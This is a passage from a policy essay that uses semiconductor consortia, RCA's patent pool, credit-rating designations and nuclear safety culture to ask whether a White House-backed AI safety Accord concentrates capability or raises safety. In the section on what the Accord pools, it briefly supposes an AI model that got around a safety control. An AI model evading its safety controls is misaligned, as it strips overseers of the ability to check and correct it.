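Sales can be a poor guide to capability. In the late 1990s, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon together had 79% of the world market for steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, while the Dutch company ASML had 10%. But *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a briefing for Congress (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), reported that Nikon and Canon did not lead in the newer technologies of deep and extreme ultraviolet light, and that ASML had already invested heavily in extreme ultraviolet. ASML is now the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. This is an extreme case of capability concentration,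 but it isn't entrenchment, because chip makers aren't overlooking a better machine from a rival.

### Five firms and a joint laboratory

Japan's VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, persuaded many other governments to set up research consortia. (VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means putting far more circuits on each chip.) Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, reconstructed its history from interviews and internal records. In 1975, after Japanese politicians heard rumours that IBM would soon launch a new line of computers using such chips, the ruling party demanded a joint laboratory. The computer makers wanted subsidies that left them free to do as they liked, and even the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran the project, was sceptical.

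The five members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. A sixth computer maker, Oki, had belonged to MITI's earlier groupings, but the organisers dropped it because it was in serious financial trouble. They also left out consumer-electronics companies such as Sony and Sharp. The project's budget was two or three times what the members could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, argues that the money overcame their reluctance to join, since a company that refused would have fallen behind those that accepted.

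The companies argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory before choosing a wing of NEC's research centre. It had about 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, they worked on basic problems that all the companies shared, such as drawing very fine patterns and growing better silicon crystals. Two other groups, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba, did the work closer to products, with their staff spread across the companies' own sites.

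Most of the money went to those company sites. Saxonhouse, in *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?*, puts the share spent on joint laboratories at 10 to 15%. Even inside the joint laboratory, the companies kept some distance. Three of its six teams worked on fine patterning, which Kiyonori Sakakibara takes as a sign of the subject's importance. Saxonhouse's explanation is that Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu each insisted on developing electron-beam equipment separately. Those three companies supplied the leaders of the three teams.

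The patents also suggest limited sharing. The project produced more than 1,000 applications, and Kiyonori Sakakibara reports that researchers from different companies were joint inventors on 16% of them. Saxonhouse gives 8 to 12% for patents issued from the joint laboratories. But about half of the applications came from the joint laboratory, even though it received at most 15% of the budget. Patent counts may overstate the laboratory's contribution, since companies could have kept their most valuable product work secret.

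The researchers came to trust each other. Every team had staff from several companies, the laboratory opened all its rooms to everyone on Saturdays, and the managing director spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints.

### How much the government paid

Published figures for the government's share of the VLSI budget range from 22% to 60%, mostly because authors divide by different totals.

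Kiyonori Sakakibara reports that the government contributed 30 billion yen, or 43%, of a four-year budget of about 70 billion yen ($288 million at the time). Ray also reports 30 billion yen, but out of a total of 72 billion. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, the economist Mariko Sakakibara puts the public share at 22% of a 130-billion-yen programme that ran from 1975 to 1985. That is 28.6 billion yen, so her percentage is lower mainly because she counts a larger programme. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* gives the 60% figure without a total in yen. This may be the companies' share, which was about 57%, mistaken for the government's.

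The best figure for the subsidy to the 1976–80 project is 43% of its budget, but this is an overstatement because the money was an interest-free loan. Assuming an interest rate of 7% and repayment after eight years, the loan was worth about 42% of a grant of the same size, or 18% of the project's budget. The real value was probably somewhat higher, because the companies had to repay only if they made profits from the technology.

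### What the project did for Japan's position

By 1980, the project had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide or less. The head of the joint laboratory, Yasuo Tarui, said that Japan had caught up with IBM and probably passed it in electron-beam lithography. Tarui was not a neutral source, but market data support his account. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980.

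Japanese companies then came to dominate memory chips. Fujimura (2009) explains in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* why the project suited memory chips. They were a commodity with one worldwide specification, so customers chose on price and reliability. Both depended heavily on manufacturing equipment, and the equipment for printing patterns largely determined how small the circuits could be. Five rivals could therefore improve the equipment together without revealing how each combined the other steps in making a chip.

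By 1987, Japanese firms had 47% of world chip sales and American firms 37%, according to Schacht and McLoughlin. The Pentagon task force also put Japan ahead in the same period, and its comparison is better evidence of capability because it covered technology instead of sales.

Capability became less concentrated among firms worldwide, since IBM and the other American leaders now had five strong rivals. Among countries, concentration first fell as Japan caught up and then rose in memory chips as Japan pulled ahead. Inside Japan, the project's members probably gained on companies it had left out, such as Oki.

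It is much harder to say how much of this the project caused. Nearly all the large Japanese chip makers were members, so there is no good group of outsiders to compare them with, and one outsider, Oki, was failing before the project began. Japan's telephone company, NTT, had also started a VLSI programme in 1975 and was giving NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu substantial support. Ray quotes the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought the companies would probably have made the same advances anyway and that the project's main achievement may have been to speed them up. A few years' head start could still have been valuable in a market where chips went out of date quickly.

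After American companies outside the consortium complained of unfair competition, MITI announced in January 1980 that they could license the project's patents.

### 237 other consortia

One famous success is weak evidence about consortia in general, because governments and historians pay more attention to the ones that worked. Mariko Sakakibara collected data on every identifiable government-sponsored research consortium in Japan between 1959 and 1992. The 237 consortia involved 1,171 companies, which each joined between two and three on average.

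These consortia were not clearly linked to the competitiveness of Japanese industries. Sakakibara also received 398 questionnaires from senior research managers whose companies had taken part. The managers rated the typical project as a modest success. They valued it for training researchers and making their companies more aware of research, but did not think it had been critical to the companies' competitive position.

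Branstetter and Sakakibara found a more definite benefit in patent records. In their 1998 analysis, taking part in one more consortium in a year raised a firm's patents per dollar of research by between 4% and 8%. Governments like to invite firms that are already good at research, which could produce this result even if consortia had no effect. To address this, the two economists tracked each firm's patents in the relevant technology before, during and after a project, and used non-members to account for changes that affected all firms. This removes most of the obvious bias, although it can't rule out that firms joined just when they expected a breakthrough.

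The gain was small, but firms that already did a lot of research tended to benefit more. They were also more likely to join, as were firms that had joined before. A long series of consortia could therefore widen the gap between an industry's research leaders and everyone else, even if no single project made much difference.

Consortia produced more patents when they concentrated on basic research and when their members had similar technologies and competed less directly for customers. A later study of American consortia sponsored by the Commerce Department also found that similar technology helped. AI developers fit this pattern only partly. They use similar methods, so they could learn a lot from each other, but several sell nearly the same product to the same customers.

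### The consortia that did not restore the lead

Japan had lost its lead by 1997, when American firms had 46% of world chip sales and Japanese firms had 36%. Japan responded with what Fujimura calls "an armada of projects", modelled on VLSI.

The Japanese chip consortium ASET produced 246 patent applications in its first phase, but the industry took little notice. ASET's results were mostly meant to improve manufacturing equipment, but the equipment makers had no direct part in the research. Two other consortia, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building on the same kind of insulating material, but their researchers learned about each other's results only at public seminars and conferences. Japanese suppliers of chip materials, who had about 70% of the world market, set up their own consortium.

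The technology had also become harder to divide up. New materials such as copper affected several manufacturing steps at once, so chip makers, equipment makers and materials suppliers all had to know what the others were doing. That meant sharing the knowledge that set one company apart from another. Most companies in Selete kept their own projects going in parallel, and one engineer there said the top companies were ahead of the consortium. If their own work failed, they could use Selete's process as a backup, and second-tier companies would use it anyway. A consortium like that mainly helps weaker firms catch up, so it can reduce concentration within a country without improving the country's best firms.

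MITI did worse when it tried to move beyond catching up. The Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, aimed to build computers that could reason like people. The government paid about 54 billion yen over ten years, and companies contributed only by lending researchers. Ray cites a Nature article arguing that neural networks and other approaches already looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but that MITI had to keep going because it had promised the finance ministry a machine with 1,000 processors. The largest machines shown at the end of the project had 256 processors. Saxonhouse blames the lack of corporate money and market pressure, which left the project's leaders free to ignore their mistakes.

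The VLSI members knew roughly what they had to match because IBM was ahead of them, whereas frontier AI developers have nobody to copy. A joint programme to make their models more capable might therefore turn out more like the Fifth Generation than like VLSI. The economic model of joint research does not account for this risk.

### Who could build the EUV machine

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. Lasers produce the light by hitting 50,000 drops of tin a second. Air and glass would absorb this light, so extremely smooth mirrors guide it onto the silicon in a vacuum. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the technology from laboratories in Japan and the United States in the 1980s to ASML's monopoly.

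Three American national laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. When the Energy Department stopped funding it, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed the consortium EUV LLC in 1997 and promised the laboratories $250 million over three years. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), this covered all of the laboratories' EUV costs, and other American companies could join for at least $5 million. The government backed the consortium without subsidising it, since the companies paid for access to more than 100 researchers and the rights to their inventions.

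The members made chips, so they needed another company to turn the research into a machine they could buy. At the start of 1998, they were negotiating with Nikon, the market leader. Critics objected that Nikon would get technology American taxpayers had originally paid for, and might then put the American toolmakers, who had less than 10% of the market, out of business. Supporters replied that the consortium was paying for the work and should be free to pick the best manufacturer.

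The government had written a "net U.S. benefit" clause into the agreement, which required participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. The government prevented EUV LLC from licensing the technology to Japanese toolmakers. It let ASML join in 1999, over some officials' objections, after ASML promised to build an American factory, buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers and share what it had learned in a European consortium. Intel had pushed for ASML's admission because it wanted faster progress.

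EUV LLC's former head wrote that the bar on Japanese suppliers "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". This is plausible because Nikon was still choosing between technologies at the time, and a licence might have led it to choose EUV several years earlier.

But the rule can't explain the monopoly by itself. Japan had its own government-funded EUV consortium from 1998, which was exchanging results with EUV LLC by 2001 and reported a working prototype in 2002. Nikon and Canon had also backed the wrong technologies. Canon spent years on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams, which it didn't abandon until 2005. Nikon was apparently still not fully committed to EUV in 2003, when Intel bought $90 million of its bonds partly to secure that commitment.

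Most of the cost came after EUV LLC closed in 2004. Toolmakers had quoted $15–20 million for a machine in 2001, but by 2010 the price was $120 million. Canon had dropped out by 2009, and Nikon left in 2011. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC promised ASML $6 billion in return for shares and further EUV work, 24 times what EUV LLC had promised the laboratories. Customers began buying products with EUV-made chips only in 2019. With costs this high and so few buyers, the market might have ended up with one supplier even if Nikon had been in the consortium from the beginning. Excluding Nikon probably made ASML more likely to win and reduced the chance of having two suppliers.

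It also failed to save the American toolmakers. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, which was the last of them by VerWey's account.

The capability to build advanced lithography machines is much less concentrated among countries than among firms. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of its machine. The mirrors come from Germany, the light source from a San Diego company that ASML bought, and much of the equipment and material used with it from Japan. But the Dutch government blocks ASML from selling the machine to China, so control over the finished product matters even when the parts come from several countries.

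The monopoly also affects what governments can do now. In December 2025, the US government said it would invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new laser for EUV. insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025) explains that xLight hopes to fit its lasers into ASML's machines. California Insider's *US Investing up to $150 Million in Chip Laser Startup xLight* mentions another start-up, Substrate, that is trying to build a rival machine.

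### What the Accord pools

The Accord's signatories are pooling safety standards. They did not agree to pool computing power, model weights or training methods.

The Accord has no joint laboratory or budget for making models more capable, so it can't build up its members the way the VLSI project did. It doesn't directly help signatories pull ahead of outsiders, or the United States pull ahead of other countries. Some knowledge could still leak between signatories, because a company that explains how its model got around a safety control may also reveal how the model works. That would mostly help the weaker signatories.

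The Accord also has no rule like EUV LLC's about who could receive the technology. Nvidia, the only signatory that mainly sells chips, did not promise to favour the others. If the signatories ever used their meetings to decide which developers were safe enough to buy advanced chips, that could concentrate capability far more than any safety standard would.

Pooling could more easily begin in a different programme, the Genesis Mission, which orders the Energy Department and science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting about it between officials and 24 technology companies. The mission's purpose is government use of AI, not joint research among rivals. But EUV LLC also began with companies working through the Energy Department, and it later mattered who got the rights to the results.

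Standards can also concentrate capability, though more slowly, because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. Suppose the internal team, outside auditor and board committee together cost $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue but 10% for one with $100 million, and the smaller company would probably take the money from its research budget. This problem doesn't arise while the Accord binds only its signatories, but it would if customers or regulators began to expect the same from everyone. A standard that applied only above a certain level of capability would avoid most of the problem.

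A standard can also favour one way of building AI. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor it during deployment, as the Accord requires, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run. If the signatories make monitoring a general standard, open developers may be unable to comply however careful they are. Smaller developers were uneasy even before the Accord. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed in August to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and that the public could not see the framework.

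Standards can spread capability too. If the signatories published their tests, a small developer could use them instead of paying to develop its own. The Accord would then lower the cost of building a safe model for everyone, including companies abroad.

The auditors may be the closest parallel to ASML. Each signatory has to hire one, and few organisations are likely to know enough about frontier models to do the job well. An auditor that works for several signatories will learn faster than one that works for none. If the signatories or the task force also drew up a short list of acceptable auditors, other auditors would have little chance to catch up. A mistake in one listed auditor's methods could then go unnoticed at every company that used it.

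## What official endorsement does for the chosen firms

The president signed a safety pact alongside six AI companies, which came close to publishing a list of approved developers. Companies left out have reason to worry that the pact could steer business to those six whether or not they are the best, as a list of approved auditors would for the firms on it.

One way to tell whether a firm is entrenched or leads because its products are better is to ask how much better a rival would have to be to win a customer. Suppose a hospital values each percentage point of diagnostic accuracy at $20,000 a year, and two developers charge the same price. The hospital's lawyers approve any signatory of the Accord at once but require extra checks costing $100,000 a year for anyone else. An outsider's model then has to be more than five points more accurate to win the contract. If the signatory's model is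 eight points more accurate, the signatory would have won without signing. If its model is three points less accurate and it still wins, it is entrenched, even though its market share is the same as in the first case.

Access to computing power gives some firms an advantage that depends on neither better products nor official favour. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power.

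The argument that endorsement entrenches firms has four premises:

1. Being named brings a firm customers, capital or access that outsiders can't get.
2. The benefit continues after the firm stops performing better than its rivals.
3. The named firms shape the rules that follow.
4. Outsiders bear those rules at higher cost.

If an endorsement brings a firm customers who leave as soon as a rival has a better model, the benefit is only temporary. Influence over rules is one way to make the benefit last.

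### RCA and the patent pool

After the First World War, the US Navy wanted an American company to control the country's long-distance radio. The British Marconi company was trying to buy General Electric's most powerful transmitters, and naval officers persuaded General Electric not to sell. In October 1919, General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American subsidiary. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of its stock, and an admiral sat in on its board meetings.

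The Navy also encouraged the companies to share patents. By 1921, RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit (which used radio to direct its banana ships) had licensed their radio patents to each other. The licenses let them make the improved vacuum tube that everyone needed. Neither Marconi nor AT&T had been able to make it legally, because Marconi held the patent on the basic tube and AT&T held the patent on the part that turned it into an amplifier. The companies in the pool also divided up the business, with General Electric and Westinghouse making radio receivers and RCA selling them.

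RCA therefore had official favour and access to patents that no outsider could match, but it did not win most of the customers. Demand for home receivers grew rapidly in the early 1920s, and hundreds of small manufacturers entered the market, many of which ignored the patents. RCA seems to have had less than a fifth of American radio sales in 1922 and about a seventh in 1924.

RCA did better by charging its competitors. From 1927, it licensed the larger manufacturers for 7.5% of their sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. The minimum meant that companies with sales below about $1.3 million paid a higher rate, and one with sales of $500,000 would have paid 20%. Like Sematech's dues, these terms favoured large firms. The licences also required manufacturers to buy their first set of tubes from RCA, until the courts stopped this.

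The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in May 1930. The consent decree of November 1932 required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their shares in RCA and ended the exclusive licences. But RCA kept the right to license the pooled patents, and it went on collecting royalties from most of the American radio industry until a second antitrust decree in 1958, long after the Navy's reason for wanting an American radio company had faded.

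The best objection to treating RCA as a case of endorsement is that its success came from the patents. RCA also built a strong research laboratory, so some of its later royalties were payment for real inventions. The Navy's endorsement would probably have been worth little without the patent pool, although the Navy may have been needed to form it. The Accord creates no comparable patent pool.

### The ratings that regulators required

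Credit-rating agencies are a cleaner test, because firms needed the status itself. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted a simple way to set the safety margin brokers should hold against their bonds. It let them hold less against bonds with a good rating from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC immediately gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

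The Senate Banking Committee's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006) describes how use of the term spread. The SEC had adopted it solely for the rule on brokers, but later limited money market funds to debt that a recognised agency had rated highly. Congress, state legislatures, foreign regulators and the drafters of private contracts also began using the term. The Cato Institute (2007) describes its adoption by bank and insurance regulators. A company that wanted to sell bonds to these investors had to buy a rating from a recognised agency, even if it thought another agency did better work.

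Outsiders found it extremely hard to get the same status. The SEC had not defined the term after three decades and had no formal application process. An agency needed national recognition to get the designation, but such recognition was hard to win without it. Rating and Investment Information, a leading Japanese agency, tried for ten years. The Justice Department warned in 1998 that the SEC's proposed criteria would probably create "a nearly insurmountable barrier to new entry". By 2006, the SEC recognised only five agencies, and S&P and Moody's had about 80% of the industry's revenue. Issuers usually bought two ratings, so the two leaders, which one smaller rival called a "partner monopoly", hardly had to compete with each other.

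Official recognition clearly brought these firms customers, but it is less clear that it explains their dominance. John Moody had been publishing ratings since the early twentieth century, and investors take years to trust a new agency. The SEC picked these firms because they already led the market. We can find out what the status added by looking at what happened when the agencies performed badly and when Congress opened the list.

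The credit rating agencies performed badly. They failed to warn investors in time about the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom. A few years later they gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and the official inquiry into the financial crisis found that this helped cause the recession, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2013). Between those two failures, on 29 September 2006, Congress passed a law that replaced the informal designation with registration. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating* (2007) put the law into effect. There are now ten registered agencies.

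| End of year | Share of all outstanding ratings held by S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 98.8% |
| 2012 | 96.5% |
| 2023 | 94.2% |

Over 16 years that included the worst failure in the industry's history, the three leaders' share of revenue fell by less than five percentage points. It rose from 94% to 94.7% between 2011 and 2012. The 2012 figure comes from Carrier Management and the others from the SEC (2025).

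The table somewhat overstates the three leaders' dominance. Ratings of government bonds make up 77% of the total, and the leaders have nearly all of those. Without government bonds, their share in 2023 was 79%. For asset-backed securities, which pay out from a pool of loans, it was 67%. A.M. Best, a specialist, rated more insurance companies than anyone else. Many outstanding ratings are also years old, so new entrants would gain share slowly even if they were winning a lot of new business.

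The leaders' hold also depends on the rules that buyers follow. According to GAO, concentration stayed high after the reform partly because the new agencies had had little time, the financial crisis had shrunk part of the market, and many private contracts and investment guidelines named particular agencies. Congress's reform left thousands of these private documents unchanged, and such guidelines can last a long time. An opinion piece in Open Banker reports that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes.

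By contrast, American insurance regulators have accepted ratings from any registered agency when setting insurers' capital requirements. Small and medium agencies issue more than 80% of the private (unpublished) ratings on insurers' investments. If smaller agencies do this well when a buyer's rules treat all agencies equally, reputation can't fully explain the leaders' position.

But some of that success may have come from being less strict. The insurance regulators now worry about "blind reliance" on ratings and have started building their own checks. The SEC's examiners found that one small agency had rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. In August 2026, the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, for two more kinds of rating, according to the agency's press release (Egan-Jones, 2026). A list that anyone can join doesn't protect incumbents, but it also gives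 buyers very little information. The Accord would face this problem if it admitted any developer willing to promise good conduct.

### What presidential favour has been worth

No rule requires anyone to buy from a company that signed the Accord. That is the biggest difference from the credit-rating designation, which had a rule attached from the start. Buyers could still treat a signature as a sign of quality, but they would be inferring a lot from a short list.

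Besides Microsoft and Amazon, several companies that publish their models' weights are missing from the list. In July 2026, 25 companies and groups signed an open letter urging Washington not to crack down on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Nvidia and Meta signed both the letter and the Accord, while Microsoft, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed only the letter. A customer can't tell from a list of six names which other companies refused, which would fail an audit and which were never invited.

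Two months is too short to measure an effect on sales, and the companies' finances were also changing quickly for other reasons. By the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's plan to go public had leaked. Earlier episodes offer better evidence.

On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle stood beside Trump at the White House as he announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The government put in no money. SoftBank's shares rose by more than 10% the next day and Oracle's by about 7%. Investors had learned about both the spending plan and Trump's support for it, so we can't tell from the share prices how much difference his support made. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion that spring in a round led by SoftBank, which was already its partner.

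Presidential endorsement of Stargate did not stop Anthropic, which had no part in the project, from catching up with OpenAI. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus of September 2026 laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, well above what OpenAI was seeking. Stargate may still have helped OpenAI build data centres faster than it otherwise would have.

Anthropic also lost official favour for a while. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department later demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a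 supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Anthropic's annualised revenue still grew, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 0.3% of the August figure. Private customers, many of them buying coding tools, evidently cared more about the product than about the president's opinion of the company.

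This is fairly strong evidence against the first premise for companies of Anthropic's size, but much weaker evidence for small ones. A start-up that depends on a few government contracts could go bankrupt before a court heard its case, and a start-up without a famous model has more to gain from official endorsement. The test is also incomplete because the court order limited the damage the government could do.

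Official favour has also shifted quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Oracle and OpenAI signed a pledge on electricity costs at an earlier White House event in March, according to Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026). Anthropic was not among them, although Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had made such a pledge of its own. At the end of September, Amodei signed the Accord with Trump, seven months after the president had banned Anthropic's products from the government.

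Favour that changes this fast is a poor basis for lasting advantage. It could still do a different harm, because companies that can lose it at any time have a reason to avoid annoying the White House. Close ties between an American company and its government can also put off foreign buyers. In June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the British government began to assess the effects of losing access to American models.

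South Korea has tried a form of endorsement that firms can lose. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build national AI models with computing power and data from the state. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams regularly and drop the weakest until two remained. In January 2026, it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, whose parent company runs the country's leading search engine. The ministry decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it contained a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then gave a place to a start-up, Motif Technologies.

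A contest like this addresses the worry that firms will keep their official status after their performance slips, because a chosen firm has to keep earning its place and an outsider can still get in. But the choice reflects the government's priorities. The judges excluded Naver for relying on foreign technology, which matters to a government that wants national independence but may not matter to a hospital that wants an accurate model. The winners could also become entrenched once the contest and its evaluations end.

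The Accord has no equivalent of South Korea's eliminations. If a signatory's safety work deteriorates, the White House can stop inviting the company to meetings, but its signatory status has no expiry date.

### Who writes the rules that follow

The signatories had a large say in the standard the public will judge them by. Stan reports that Zuckerberg's idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, who helped win over the other guests at the White House. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

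Leading companies have delayed rules as well as written them. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to postpone an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models.

The federal framework for reviewing models before release may matter more for competition than either episode. Under the August 2026 version that Nolan describes, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and a list of "trusted partners" gets early access to the most powerful models. The government published neither the list nor the criteria, and a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing. Outsiders can't buy early access to a rival's model or to a customer's new security tools. Trusted-partner status is the closest current parallel to the credit-rating designation,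 and it shares the flaw of having no public criteria.

The signatories had influence long before anyone endorsed them, but the Accord makes their access regular. Zuckerberg could draft it because he already ran one of the world's largest companies and had a seat at a state dinner, so the signing ceremony may have been a result of his influence and added little to it. But at their meetings with each other and with the task force, the signatories will see proposals early and have many chances to change them. A small developer might get one chance, during a public consultation, if there is one.

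The signatories also disagree with each other. OpenAI supported the executive order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and the July letter on open-weight models divided them too. These companies would find it hard to agree on a rule that favoured all six of them, but they might more easily agree on one that mainly burdened companies outside the group.

### Safety rules as a moat

Critics who say safety rules protect the leading laboratories usually argue that a leading company warns the public about the dangers of AI, and the government responds with expensive requirements that the company can afford but its smaller rivals can't. Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of this strategy and calls it "regulatory capture". In August 2026 he added that an agency for testing AI would be like a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known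 for their long queues.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, and others apply only to the most advanced models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic backed, imposes its strictest requirements only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

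Anthropic's current proposal goes further than that law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of models above a computing-power threshold for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

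Exempting models below a threshold deals with the simplest version of the charge, that testing costs keep out new competitors. Suppose that testing a model costs $20 million. That adds 1% for a company that spends $2 billion on training, which won't keep out anyone who could raise the $2 billion. The tests would double the bill for a start-up that spends $20 million on training, but its model would be far below the threshold and so exempt.

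The choice of threshold matters, though. A rule based on revenue exempts a new company that has raised billions and sold nothing, even if its model is as dangerous as anyone's. A rule based on computing power covers that company but becomes outdated. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and much smaller companies will cross the threshold. That is a reason to raise it regularly, but better methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. No fixed threshold can account for both, so somebody has to keep revising it, and the leading companies will be well placed to advise on how.

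Delay could hurt a challenger more than the direct cost does. A company with a popular product keeps earning money while its next model waits for approval, but a challenger whose only model is waiting earns nothing. Sacks has a point about queues, and authorising several private testers would shorten them, but a short list of testers with official status would itself resemble the credit-rating designation.

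Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a model's release as well as block it. Open-weight developers cannot monitor their models after release, and they cannot withdraw them either, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, but a rule that relied on withdrawing models after release would leave very little room for them, even when the developer is small.

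Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that big chains probably find it easier to comply. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but building a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Frontier AI already has only a few serious competitors, so a rule that kept out even one or two more would matter for competition.

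It is hard to infer the companies' motives from their positions. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from barriers to competitors if they are ahead, and Meta and xAI would gain from having no rules if they are behind, so each company's stance fits both self-interest and sincere belief. A proposal's requirements, and whom they apply to, are more useful evidence. A company that wanted barriers to competitors would resist exemptions for small ones, and Anthropic has asked for such exemptions.

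However, a legal exemption doesn't determine what customers want. Nolan describes two predictions about open-weight models, which the federal review framework appears to leave out. Some observers thought the exclusion would help their developers catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would drift towards closed models that looked "government-approved". The credit-rating agencies make that fear plausible, because private investors kept requiring ratings from the three original agencies after the law stopped favouring them.

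Amodei's reply also doesn't cover the Accord itself, which has no threshold. Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", but a developer with 30 employees would have to meet the same requirements as Google to join.

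## Whether an industry body can raise safety standards

Requirements like the Accord's are justified only if they make companies safer. The four layers determine who checks a company's controls and who hears the results, but each company decides how good its controls should be. Any gain in safety therefore depends largely on whether rivals can change how each other's organisations behave. American nuclear operators seem to have done this after 1979, and airlines probably did too. Chemical companies tried a scheme that looked similar on paper, but its members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

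### Safety culture, policy and compliance

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. It caught on before anyone had properly defined it. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Put simply, it is the shared habits and priorities that make an organisation put safety before output when the two conflict.

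The group expected people in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already". Many would have been thinking of their written policies or their record of following rules, but a company can have both without a safety culture.

The IAEA group wanted senior managers at every operator to write a safety policy stating that safety overrides production schedules, and to give it to all staff. It also wanted them to provide enough money and experienced staff, set clear lines of authority, and create an independent internal unit to scrutinise safety work and report near the top of the organisation. The Accord's internal checking team resembles that unit.

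The group thought good practices were essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". Nobody can write a rule for every situation, so safety depends both on compliance and on what people do when no rule applies.

Suppose an AI company promises to delay any model that fails its safety tests, and it runs every test before each release. A week before a launch, an engineer sees the model do something strange that none of the tests covers. If she keeps quiet because she expects a delay to hurt her career, the company has still kept its promise. In a company with a strong safety culture, she would report it and her manager would postpone the launch to find out what happened.

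Outsiders can't observe an attitude directly, so the IAEA group proposed looking for its visible effects. It wrote questions for organisations to ask about themselves and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. An auditor who confirms that a company's controls operate as intended has mainly measured compliance. An inspector has to know the work well enough to notice problems that aren't on any list in order to judge the culture.

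### How nuclear operators inspect each other

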